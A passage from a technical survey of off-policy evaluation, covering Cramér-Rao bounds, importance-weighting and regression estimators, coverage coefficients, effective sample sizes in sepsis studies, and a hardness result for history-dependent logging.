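where $v(x)$ is the target policy's average reward in context $x$. The first part is the same sum as before, averaged over contexts. The second reflects chance in which contexts happened to arrive, and no choice of logging policy can reduce it.

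### A singular matrix and the direction that matters

When $\mu(C)=0$, the matrix has a zero on its diagonal and is *singular*, meaning it has no inverse. Here the zero arises because $\theta_C$ can take any value without changing the probability of any data, as in the argument from two environments with the same log. In other models, the data can determine a parameter even when the matrix is singular, because the information describes only infinitesimal changes. For example, if the data are normal with mean $\theta^3$, the information about $\theta$ is zero at $\theta=0$, but a large enough sample still determines $\theta$.

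A singular matrix also does no harm if the question does not involve the missing parameter. For any smooth model, let $g$ be the gradient of the target policy's value, which lists how much the value changes when each parameter rises slightly. The general form of the bound is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)\ \ge\ g^{\top}I^{-1}g.$$

In the single decision, $g$ is the list of probabilities $\pi(a)$. If the target policy never chooses C, then C's entry in $g$ is zero and a shortage of records of C does not make the estimate less precise. When the matrix is singular but $g$ has no component in the directions without information, a pseudo-inverse $I^{\dagger}$ replaces $I^{-1}$ and inverts the matrix only in the remaining directions. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) uses this version for a model that turns a list of numbers into probabilities of several outcomes. Adding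 the same amount to every number changes neither the probabilities nor the expected reward, so the matrix is singular but $g$ has no component in that direction.

The original log has no records of C, but it is enough to compare the new policy with the earlier rival, which chooses B and C half the time each. The gradient of the difference between the two policies' values is 0.2 for A, −0.2 for B and 0 for C, so the smallest standard error with 10,000 records is 0.0033.

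An analyst therefore cannot use a score for the log alone to judge whether the log is good enough, because the same data can be excellent for one target policy and nearly worthless for another. An organisation that knows its target policy in advance can choose logging probabilities that make $g^{\top}I^{-1}g$ small. Douglas and colleagues study this kind of design problem.

The vector $I^{-1}g$ is the direction in which the value changes most for a given small change in the log's distribution, and Li and colleagues place their competing environments along it. In the amended example, moving along this direction until the value is 0.025 higher raises C's average reward by about 0.05, B's by 0.003 and A's by 0.0002. With 100 records of C, a difference of 0.05 is about one standard error.

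### Which estimators reach the bound?

The bound has little practical use unless some estimator comes close to it. Li and colleagues compare two estimators against the bound and find that the more popular one can be far worse.

Inverse propensity weighting has a mean squared error of exactly $(V_1+V_2)/n$, where

$$V_2=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}\theta_a^2-V^2.$$

The extra term comes from chance in how often each action appears. If C turns up 120 times in the log instead of the expected 100, each record still has a weight of 50, so C's contribution to the estimate is 20% too large. In the example, with an average reward of 0.5 for every action, the extra term raises the standard error from 0.025 to 0.036. $V_2$ can be arbitrarily larger than $V_1$. If the analyst records the same outcomes as 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, the problem is no harder and $V_1$ stays the same, but the standard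 error of inverse propensity weighting rises to about 0.53.

Their second estimator, the regression estimator, averages the logged rewards of each action separately and combines the averages using the target policy's probabilities. It is the direct method with a separate average for each action. Inverse propensity weighting gives the same estimate if the analyst divides by the observed frequency of each action instead of its true logging probability. In large samples, the observed frequencies give a better estimate than the true probabilities because they correct for an action that appeared more often than expected. Li and colleagues prove that the error of the regression estimator approaches $V_1/n$ as the log grows.

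One of their simulations has ten actions with average rewards from 0.1 to 1 and a reward variance of 0.01. The target policy chooses each action in proportion to its average reward. When the target policy itself produced the log, $V_1$ is 0.01 and $V_2$ is 0.06, so even then averaging the rewards gives a variance seven times the bound, while the regression estimator's variance approaches the bound.

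The regression estimator does badly when there are many actions and few records, because it assigns a reward of 0 to every action that is not in the log. Suppose the logging and target policies both choose uniformly among 10,000 items, every item always gives a reward of 1, and the log has 5,000 records. About 61% of the items never appear in the log, so the regression estimate averages 0.39. Inverse propensity weighting gives exactly 1, because all its weights are 1. Li and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the ratio of the regression estimator's error to the best achievable error can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

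With contexts, the formula from Kallus and colleagues gives the large-sample minimum that a well-fitted doubly robust estimator reaches.

### Bounds for sequences

Jiang and Li extend the bound to sequences of decisions. The unknown parameters are the transition probabilities, which must sum to 1 for each action in each state, so they use a version of the Cramér-Rao bound for constrained parameters. The gradient entry for a transition is the target policy's probability of reaching that state and action, multiplied by the value of what follows. The information about the transition is proportional to the logging policy's probability of reaching the same state and action. The resulting bound again contains a squared target probability divided by a logging probability.

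In the form that Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, use for rewards at every step, and with the contribution of the starting state included, the bound for $n$ recorded runs is

$$\frac1n\Big\{\operatorname{Var}\big[V_1(s_1)\big]+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{d_t^{\mu}(s,a)}\operatorname{Var}\big[r_t+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

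Here $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that the target policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $V_t(s)$ is its expected reward from step $t$ onward. This bound replaces the variance of a single reward with the variance of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. The bound is infinite if the target policy visits a state-action pair that the logging policy never visits, unless the outcome there is deterministic. Some measures of partial coverage are also based on the ratios between the two policies' visit probabilities.

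This formula assumes that the analyst can recognise the same state when two runs reach it by different paths. Jiang and Li have a second bound for an analyst who makes no such assumption and treats the entire history as the state. It replaces the ratio of visits with $\rho_{1:t}$, the product of the ratios $\pi/\mu$ for all the actions so far:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,\operatorname{Var}\big(V(s_t)\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big)\Big].$$

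The lower limit on the standard error can depend heavily on what the analyst knows about the state. In one example, each run has ten steps with a choice between actions A and B at each step. The logging policy chooses them with equal probability, and the target policy always chooses A. The only reward comes at the end and depends only on the last action. If that action is A, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the analyst treats the history as the state, 10,000 runs give a standard error of at least 0.16, because only about ten runs match the target policy at every step. If the analyst knows that earlier actions do not affect the current state, the half of the runs that end in A are useful, and the limit falls to 0.007.

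Recognising states does not help if they rarely appear in the log. Li and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start. If the logging policy chooses each action half the time, only about one 20-step run in a million moves forward at every step. The ratio of the new policy's visits to the logging policy's at the end of the chain is therefore as large as the product of the action ratios.

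*Marginalised importance sampling*, the method of Xie and colleagues, exploits recognisable states. It works forward from the start and estimates how often the target policy would be in each state at each step, weighting every recorded transition by the ratio for that step's action alone. For large $n$, its mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s)^2}{d_t^{\mu}(s)}\operatorname{Var}_{\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\big(r_t+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)\,\Big|\,s\Big],$$

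where the sum again includes a term for the starting state. This equals Jiang and Li's bound plus a term for chance in which actions the logging policy took in each state. The added term plays the same role as $V_2$. In the worst case the bound grows with the square of the horizon $H$ and the added term with its cube, so the method can miss the bound by a factor of $H$. That is still a great improvement on weighting whole histories. In simulations with 1,024 runs, the relative error of the marginalised method grew roughly as $\sqrt H$, whereas the older method was better at short horizons and deteriorated quickly at longer ones.

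Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, remove the extra factor of $H$ in the same way as for a single decision, by replacing the action weights with observed averages of rewards and transitions for each pair of state and action. Their estimator reaches the bound in large samples when there are finitely many states and actions. These averages are not available when actions are continuous or far outnumber the records. Xie and colleagues conjecture that no method can then remove the factor of $H$, and they point to a proof of the analogous claim for contextual bandits. For problems of that kind, the Cramér-Rao bound puts the achievable error too low.

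The same approach applies to quantities other than the average total reward. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) derive a Cramér-Rao bound for estimating the probability that a run's total reward falls below a given threshold. Measures of risk can be computed from these probabilities. The paper's doubly robust estimator attains the bound when its model of the environment is correct.

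### Where the criterion can mislead

The bound applies to unbiased estimators and, in large samples, to *regular* estimators, whose error distribution stays the same when the environment changes too little for the log to detect reliably. Some such condition is necessary because an estimator that always returns 0.5 has zero variance, and it has no error in an environment where the true value is 0.5.

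When there are few records, requiring an estimate to be unbiased can make it less accurate. Ignoring C's records and guessing the midpoint of its reward range puts the policy's value off by at most 0.25, apart from the small error for A and B. When C's logging probability is 0.00001, an unbiased estimate has a standard error of at least 0.79, about three times as large. The known range of the rewards also provides information, but an unbiased estimator cannot make full use of it.

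Li and colleagues also give a lower bound for finite logs that covers biased estimators. Under their theorem, the worst-case mean squared error is at least $V_1/(4n)$, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.013 in the example with 100 expected records of C. The theorem gives no condition on $n$, but it needs one. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, a constant guess of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, while $V_1/(4n)$ grows without limit as an action that the target policy uses becomes rarer in the log.

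The bound is also *local*, since it depends on the variances in the true environment and on how easily the data distinguish that environment from nearby ones. This matters most for rare failures. Suppose the outcome is 1 for a failure, and C fails once in 1,000 uses. With a logging probability of 0.01 and 10,000 records, C adds only 0.0016 to the smallest standard error of the target policy's failure rate, since a rare event has a small variance. But about 90% of such logs contain no failure of C. If C failed 3% of the time, about 5% of logs would still contain none, and the target policy's failure rate would be about 1.5 percentage points higher, which is more than nine times C's contribution to the standard error. A certificate has to exclude such environments, so a small Cramér-Rao bound does not show that the log can support a certificate.

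Finally, the theorems on attaining the bound apply to large samples. Yin and Wang's guarantee requires, among other conditions, that $n$ exceed $16\log n$ divided by the smallest probability with which the logging policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. If that probability is 0.001, this condition alone requires more than about 195,000 runs. The estimator may do well with fewer runs, but their theorem does not establish that.

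### Information that comes from the model

Fisher information depends on both the data and the model. Jiang and Li stress that the bound depends on the choice of parameters, which encodes what the analyst claims to know already. Assuming more structure lowers the bound. But they caution that each assumption also makes the estimate less credible, so they put the bound for whole histories first.

Return to the original log, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and suppose that A, B and C are doses of 1, 2 and 3 units of a drug. If each dose has its own unknown average reward, the information about C is zero. Now assume instead that the average reward is a straight line in the dose, $\theta_0+\theta_1\times\text{dose}$. There are two parameters, and the two logged doses suffice to estimate both. With $\phi(a)=(1,\text{dose})$, the information matrix is $\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\sum_a\mu(a)\,\phi(a)\phi(a)^{\top}$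 and the gradient of the value is $\sum_a\pi(a)\,\phi(a)=(1,\,2.3)$. The bound works out at $17\,\sigma^2/n$. The same 10,000 records then give very different answers:

| Assumption about average rewards | Smallest standard error |
|---|---|
| Each dose has its own average | infinite |
| The averages lie on a straight line | 0.021 |
| All doses have the same average | 0.005 |

Under the straight-line assumption, a log with no uses of C appears more informative than the earlier log, which had about 100 uses of C and gave a limit of 0.025 without that assumption.

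Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, work out the general case for sequences. Their subject is a method that fits value functions backward from the last step, using any smooth model, including a neural network. The method attains a Cramér-Rao bound in which the mismatch between policies depends on the class of functions $\mathcal F$ that the model can represent:

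$$1+\chi^2_{\mathcal F}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f^2]}.$$

The two expectations are averages over the target policy's visits and the log's. For the straight-line model of the doses, this quantity is 17, even though the log has no data at C. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function, it is infinite, because a function that is zero except at C has an average square of zero in the log. The theory also assumes that the model class can represent the exact result of every backward step.

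The usual coverage conditions change in the same way. The review *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) requires the logging policy to visit every state when each state has its own parameters. For linear models it requires only that the matrix of average products $\phi\phi^{\top}$ have no zero eigenvalue, and for smooth nonlinear models it replaces $\phi$ with the model's gradient. The log without C meets the linear condition. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) analyses coverage measures for sequences, and these measures also contain the inverse of the matrix of average products.

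If the straight-line assumption is true, the standard error of 0.021 is correct and the analyst didn't need to try C. But suppose doses 1 and 2 both have an average reward of 0.5, and dose 3 is toxic and always has a reward of 0. The fitted line is then flat and gives an estimate of about 0.5 for the target policy's value, when the true value is 0.25. The error is about twelve times the standard error. Checking the fit can't reveal this error, because a straight line passes exactly through any two averages.

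## How is partial coverage measured when decisions come in sequence?

Most logs of sequential decisions cover the target policy only partly. They may contain every action the policy would take, but few runs that resemble its own from start to finish. A *coverage coefficient* measures this mismatch, and larger values mean worse coverage. Its value depends heavily on whether the analyst compares whole runs, visits to states, or averages of a few measured features.

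### Why weights on whole runs explode

The importance weight of a run is the product of the weights at its steps:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the target policy is deterministic and the logging policy takes the same action with probability 1/2 at each step. A logged run of 20 steps then matches the target policy throughout with probability $1/2^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576. A matching run has a weight of 1,048,576, and every other run has a weight of zero. A log of 100,000 runs has a 91% chance of containing no match.

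Closer agreement between the logging and target policies increases the share of runs that match, but that share still shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If the logging policy has a 90% chance of taking the target's action at each step, about 12% of runs match over 20 steps, but only about one in 38,000 matches over 100 steps.

Randomised target policies avoid weights of zero, but the weights still become more unequal at every step. Chen and colleagues note that $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=(\mathbb{E}[r^2])^H$ when the ratios $r$ at different steps are independent and have the same distribution. In one of Xie and colleagues' test problems, the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio at each step is therefore 0.4 or 1.6, with an average square of 1.36. Over 50 steps, the average squared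 weight grows to about 4.8 million.

Such a log may show no obvious sign of a problem. At least half of the 50-step runs have a weight of 0.000014 or less, yet the average weight over all possible runs is 1. Nearly all of that average comes from extremely rare runs, which a log of ordinary size will not contain, so the recorded weights are small and the unnormalised estimate is usually far too low.

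### Counting visits instead of runs

Suppose a heating system is set to high or low at every step, and only the current setting affects what happens next. The target policy always chooses high, and the logging policy chooses each setting half the time. At step 20, the system is always on high under the target policy and on high half the time under the logging policy. The target policy therefore visits that state twice as often as the logging policy, the same ratio as at step 2. If the next choice of high is counted as well, the ratio is 4. All 262,144 sequences of settings that lead to "high" at step 20 provide data about that state.

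The ratio stays small because many paths lead to the same state, but this is not true of the last state in Li and colleagues' chain.

Comparing visits also requires a fully observed state. Suppose the heater overheats after many high settings in a row, but the log records only the current setting. A logged "high" that follows a "low" then differs from the target policy's twentieth "high" in a row, so the ratio of 2 is misleading. An analyst could include the whole history in the state to be safe, but the ratio for 20 decisions would again be 1,048,576.

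Partial observation still helps if the full state is visible from time to time. Xie and colleagues tested a problem where it was visible at every other step. They multiplied action weights only over the short stretches between those steps, which was more accurate over long horizons than multiplying them over whole runs.

### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The simplest coefficient for visits is the largest visitation ratio,

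$$C_\infty=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

Many theorems assume that this number is finite, a condition known as *concentrability*. The second-moment version averages the squared ratio over the log:

$$C_2=\sum_{s,a}d^{\mu}(s,a)\left(\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}\right)^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

This equals the average ratio over the target policy's own visits, so it never exceeds $C_\infty$. Both coefficients are 1 when the target policy visits each pair exactly as often as the logging policy does, and infinite when it visits a pair that the logging policy never visits. The Cramér-Rao bound for sequences contains the same kind of sum, with each term multiplied by the variance of the outcome.

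The two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose an emergency makes up 1% of the target policy's visits and 0.01% of the log's, and the policies are otherwise alike. Then $C_\infty$ is 100 and $C_2$ is about 2. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proves an error bound that grows with $\sqrt{C_2/n}$ for one method and a bound that grows with $C_\infty/\sqrt n$ for another. Compared with perfect coverage, the same guarantee requires about twice as many records under the first bound and 10,000 times as many under the second.

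The smaller coefficient usually gives a better idea of the error in an average reward. But a log of 10,000 records will contain only about one of the emergency, so a $C_2$ of 2 offers little assurance to someone who wants to certify a failure rate below 1%.

When there are infinitely many states, $C_\infty$ can be infinite even though every state is covered. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) gives the example of a queue in which the target policy increases the arrival rate. In the standard model, a queue with load $\rho$ (arrivals divided by service capacity) has length $s$ with probability $(1-\rho)\rho^s$. If the load is 0.5 under the logging policy and 0.6 under the target policy, the ratio of the target probability to the logging probability is $0.8\times1.2^s$. This ratio has no upper limit, so $C_\infty$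 is infinite, but $C_2$ is only 1.14. $C_2$ rises to 9 at a target load of 0.7 and is infinite at 0.75.

Mehrabi and Wager's estimator caps large ratios, which adds some bias but prevents a few records from dominating the estimate. When $C_2$ is finite, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ for a log of $T$ steps, as it would with bounded ratios. When $C_2$ is infinite, the estimator can still converge, but more slowly. They prove that no method can improve on this slower rate if the only assumption is that the process's dependence on its past fades quickly enough.

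### Mixing good and bad data

Liu and colleagues varied coverage directly in an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They gave each method logged data and a set of candidate simulators with different strengths of gravity, and the method had to choose the simulator that would best predict a target policy's performance. A share $\lambda$ of the data came from the target policy itself, and the rest came from a very different policy that offered little coverage. Most methods predicted better when $\lambda$ was large and worse as it approached zero. The experiment used only one target policy in one environment, so it supports the general trend but does not establish how quickly predictions worsen as coverage falls.

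If the well-covering fraction $\lambda$ of the log follows the target policy's visitation distribution, the combined log visits each pair at least $\lambda$ times as often as the target policy does. No ratio can then exceed $1/\lambda$, however bad the remaining data are. With $\lambda=0.1$, both $C_\infty$ and $C_2$ are at most 10, and an error that grows with $\sqrt{C_2}$ is at most about 3.2 times as large as with $\lambda=1$. A modest share of good data is therefore enough to keep the ratios moderate, but collecting it requires running the target policy or something close to it.

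### Effective sample size

Analysts who work with importance weights often report the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. In a large log with full support, the weights average about 1, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. With weights based on visits, this is $n/C_2$.

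Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how small this number can be in a large database. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients to learn a treatment policy. Every four hours the policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The test set had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended throughout their stay, and all the others had a weight of zero. (Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The formula above can only give the same number or a smaller one.)

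Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 decision intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 intervals.

The resulting estimates were poor. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted version ranked the policy of never giving either treatment highest, because it counted only patients who had needed neither. A fitted model gave a steadier estimate of about 70, but this was far too high, since a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 50 unless it also shortened their stays.

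Later in 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy of the same kind in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its estimated value under weighted importance sampling was higher than that of the clinicians' own decisions. After critics questioned the result, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system recommended only actions that clinicians took fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

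That is evidence of support at single decisions, but little evidence of support over whole stays. Even if clinicians agreed with the policy 70% of the time at each of 13 decisions, fewer than 1% of stays would match throughout. The reply concedes that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, but denies that the method favoured healthier patients, on the grounds that the AI policy prescribed more vasopressor on average than the clinicians did. But an average dose does not show which patients were weighted most heavily, and checking that requires the weights themselves.

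The choice of time step also matters. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) divided the same 18,377 intensive care stays into steps of different lengths, and trained and tested policies on each version. Their test set had about 2,750 stays.

| Hours per decision | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 4 | 162 |
| 8 | 306 |

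These figures already include two common remedies. Sun and Tang capped the weights and gave each policy a 10% chance of following the clinicians' estimated choices instead of its own. The estimated values were close to a perfect 100 for policies with a small effective sample, and fell as the effective sample grew. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate therefore tends to favor one with very little data behind it. Sun and Tang avoided this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, although they set the thresholds by hand.

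The effective sample size can be small even when the horizon is short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each and found an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Clinicians strongly favoured some of the six treatments, and the policy under evaluation often chose different ones. Rhee therefore rejected importance sampling and used a fitted value model, which estimated a small gain for the policy over the physicians. After Rhee adjusted the outcomes for how ill patients were on admission, the gain was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

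Researchers can also limit how far the new policy departs from current practice. The policies in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* make recommendations only where clinicians already treat similar patients in different ways. Their effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and at most a few hundred for earlier attempts on the same data. However, such a policy cannot recommend anything clinicians have not tried.

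### Coverage of features

When states are continuous or very numerous, almost every recorded pair of state and action is unique, and nobody can estimate the ratios pair by pair. The analyst then describes each pair by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and assumes that values are weighted sums of those features. The matching coefficient is *linear coverage*:

$$C_{\text{lin}}=\phi_\pi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi_\pi.$$

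Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector over the target policy's visits, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the log. In the earlier example of drug doses on a straight line, this number is 17, while $C_\infty$ is infinite.

The target policy affects linear coverage only through its average features. The log in that example has an average dose of 1.1 units. A policy that gives half the patients nothing and the other half 2.2 units has the same average, so its linear coverage is 1, the best possible value, even though no logged patient received either dose. If the straight-line model is correct, this policy's value is the height of the line at 1.1, which can be estimated well from the log.

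When decisions come in sequence, the standard theory of linear coverage needs a strong assumption called *Bellman completeness*. Under this assumption, for every weighted sum of features used to estimate future value, adding the reward to the average estimate at the next step gives another weighted sum of the same features. A weaker assumption requires only that the target policy's true value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards, be a weighted sum of the features.

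*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works under the weaker assumption, $Q=\phi^{\top}\theta$. The value of a pair is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next pair, on average. Multiplying that equation by $\phi$ and averaging over the log gives

$$A\theta=b,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a)\big(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',a')\big)^{\top}\big],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a)\,r],$$

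where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the target policy's action there. The standard algorithm, LSTDQ, estimates $A$ and $b$ from the log and solves for $\theta$. The estimate of the policy's value is then $\phi_0^{\top}\theta$, where $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start of a run.

The solution is unstable when $A$ is nearly singular, so earlier analyses measured coverage by $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$, where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues give for their preferred method still uses this measure. But it depends on how the features are scaled, and halving every feature makes it four times as large without changing the data or the estimate. It also does not account for where runs start, although errors in $\theta$ matter only in the direction of $\phi_0$. Its size is hard to interpret unless the log comes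 from the target policy, and it does not reduce to the accepted measures in simpler settings.

The paper replaces it with *feature-dynamics coverage*:

$$C_\phi=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^{\top}A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0.$$

To see what this measures, fit a matrix $B$ to the log so that $B\phi(s,a)$ is the best linear prediction of the features at the next pair. Then start at $\phi_0$, apply $B$ again and again, and average the results with the usual discounting:

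$$m=(1-\gamma)\big(\phi_0+\gamma B\phi_0+\gamma^2B^2\phi_0+\cdots\big).$$

If the series converges, $C_\phi=m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m$. This is linear coverage with the predicted features $m$ in place of the target policy's actual average features. With a single feature and $\gamma=0.9$, $m=\phi_0$ if $B=1$ and $m=10\phi_0$ if $B=1.1$, so a 10% increase in the fitted growth rate makes the coefficient 100 times as large.

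With one feature for every pair of state and action, $C_\phi$ equals $C_2$. If the analyst merges similar states, it equals $C_2$ in the merged model, and under Bellman completeness it equals $C_{\text{lin}}$. The new error bound says that for large $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J-J|\ \lesssim\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

apart from terms that shrink faster. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible discounted reward, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The number of features does not appear in this leading term. However, how large $n$ must be can still depend on $\sigma_{\min}(A)$. A second bound has no such requirement. It uses the estimate $\hat C_\phi$, computed with the logged versions of $A$ and $\Sigma$, and replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $d+\ln(1/\delta)$.

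### Which coefficients can be computed from the log?

An analyst can compute some of these numbers directly, while others depend on things that the log may lack.

| Coefficient | Can the analyst get it from the log? |
|---|---|
| Largest ratio $C_\infty$ | No, unless other knowledge rules out large ratios at unseen pairs |
| Second moment $C_2$ | Estimable with full support and an observed state, but unreliable if pairs with large ratios are missing |
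| Effective sample size | Yes, but only for the records that exist |
| Linear coverage $C_{\text{lin}}$ | $\Sigma$ directly; $\phi_\pi$ only through a prediction of where the target policy goes |
| Feature-dynamics coverage $\hat C_\phi$ | Yes, given the features, the target policy and the starting states |

Observed ratios can make coverage look better than it is. The emergency makes up only 0.01% of the logged data, so a log of 1,000 records may not contain it. Every recorded ratio is then 0.99, so the largest observed ratio looks excellent and the effective sample size is the full 1,000, even though the true $C_\infty$ is 100.

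The effective sample size can also be high when support is missing. In the first three-action example, the target policy chooses the unlogged action C half the time, yet with 900 records of A and 100 of B, the formula still gives 265. Comparing the two policies' action probabilities would reveal the gap. In a sequence, however, the log can't be used to estimate visitation ratios for states that the target policy reaches only after leaving the log's support.

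Feature-dynamics coverage avoids this obstacle by using a fitted linear model to predict where the target policy leads. The calculation uses features and transitions but no rewards, so it cannot detect an error in the assumed form of the value function.

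## Can a log visit every state and still be uninformative?

Coverage coefficients compare the states that two policies visit. A log can score well on them and still contain almost no information about the target policy's value. In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) gives a simple example in which an agent walks along one of two corridors that look the same.

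### A gate that erases the evidence

The corridors are lane 0 and lane 1. The log records the agent's actions but not its lane. At each step the agent can continue, pass an upper gate or pass a lower gate. The upper gate always puts it in lane 0, and the lower gate always puts it in lane 1. Continuing keeps it in its current lane, except at the first step, when it has no lane yet. Continuing at that step puts it in lane 0 in one version of the environment and in lane 1 in the other, and the analyst doesn't know which version is real. The only reward comes at the end. It is 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1, and otherwise 0.

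The target policy always continues. It stays in whichever lane the first step leads to, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

The logging policy takes each action with probability 1/3 at the first step. Until it passes a gate, it then continues with probability 2/3 and takes each gate with probability 1/6. After passing a gate, it takes the same gate again with probability 2/3 and each of the other two actions with probability 1/6.

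After a gate, the agent's lane depends only on the last gate it passed. Nothing remains of the first step's effect, so the rest of the episode has the same distribution in both versions. Only an episode without any gate helps the analyst, and with $H$ steps such an episode has probability

$$p_H=\frac13\Big(\frac23\Big)^{H-2}.$$

| Horizon $H$ | Logged episodes without a gate | Episodes needed for 90% success |
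|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 43 |
| 8 | 2.9% | 219 |
| 12 | 0.58% | 1,110 |
| 16 | 0.11% | 5,618 |
| 20 | 0.023% | 28,441 |
| 24 | 0.0045% | 143,982 |

Success means the estimate is within 1/8 of the true value. The best possible method discards every episode with a gate and takes a majority vote among the final rewards of the rest. Jajoo calculated the required numbers exactly and then tried the method on 512 simulated logs at each horizon, where it failed between 8.6% and 10.2% of the time. In every row, the log contains about 6.4 useful episodes on average. Seven fresh runs of the target policy give the same success rate at any horizon.

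For a general failure probability $\delta$ below 1/2, the theorem gives the lower bound

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2\,\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\delta)}{p_H\ln 3},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\ln\frac xy+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

At horizon 24 with $\delta=0.1$, this is about 72,000 episodes, half the exact requirement. The bound applies even to an analyst with unlimited computing time and full descriptions of both versions and both policies. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the theorem.

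The usual measures of coverage do not detect the problem. The logging policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6 after every history. From the second step on, the logged agent is in each lane with probability at least 1/3. The target policy visits no combination of lane and action more than 12 times as often as the logging policy does.

The agent's later actions are even good evidence of its current lane. Suppose continuing at the first step leads to lane 0. An agent in lane 1 must have passed the lower gate last, so it takes that gate next with probability 2/3. In lane 0, the probability is only 1/6. Jajoo expresses these properties as four constants, which are at most 6, 3, 35/9 and 9 at every horizon.

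These constants describe the lane alone, but the logging policy's behaviour also depends on the last gate it passed. If the analyst includes that memory in the state, "has never passed a gate" becomes a separate state. At step 24, only about one logged episode in 22,400 is in that state, and the coverage coefficient is at least 22,400. Estimators that count visits can't use the modest ratio of 12, because they need to know the lane. If the log showed the lane at step 2, four episodes would be enough at any horizon, since a single episode that began by continuing would show where that step leads.

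Zhang and Jiang conjectured in 2025 that conditions like these do not suffice when the logging policy depends on history. Jajoo proves the conjecture for their version of the condition on future actions and observations, which averages over the logging policy's past. The theorem does not cover a stronger version that must hold after each history.

### Errors that double at every step

Two earlier results concern problems where the analyst can see the states, but there may be too many to average one by one. The analyst instead chooses a class of candidate value functions in advance and uses the log to select one. The class is *realisable* if it contains the true value function. For a single decision, ordinary regression works well if the class is realisable and the log covers the features well.

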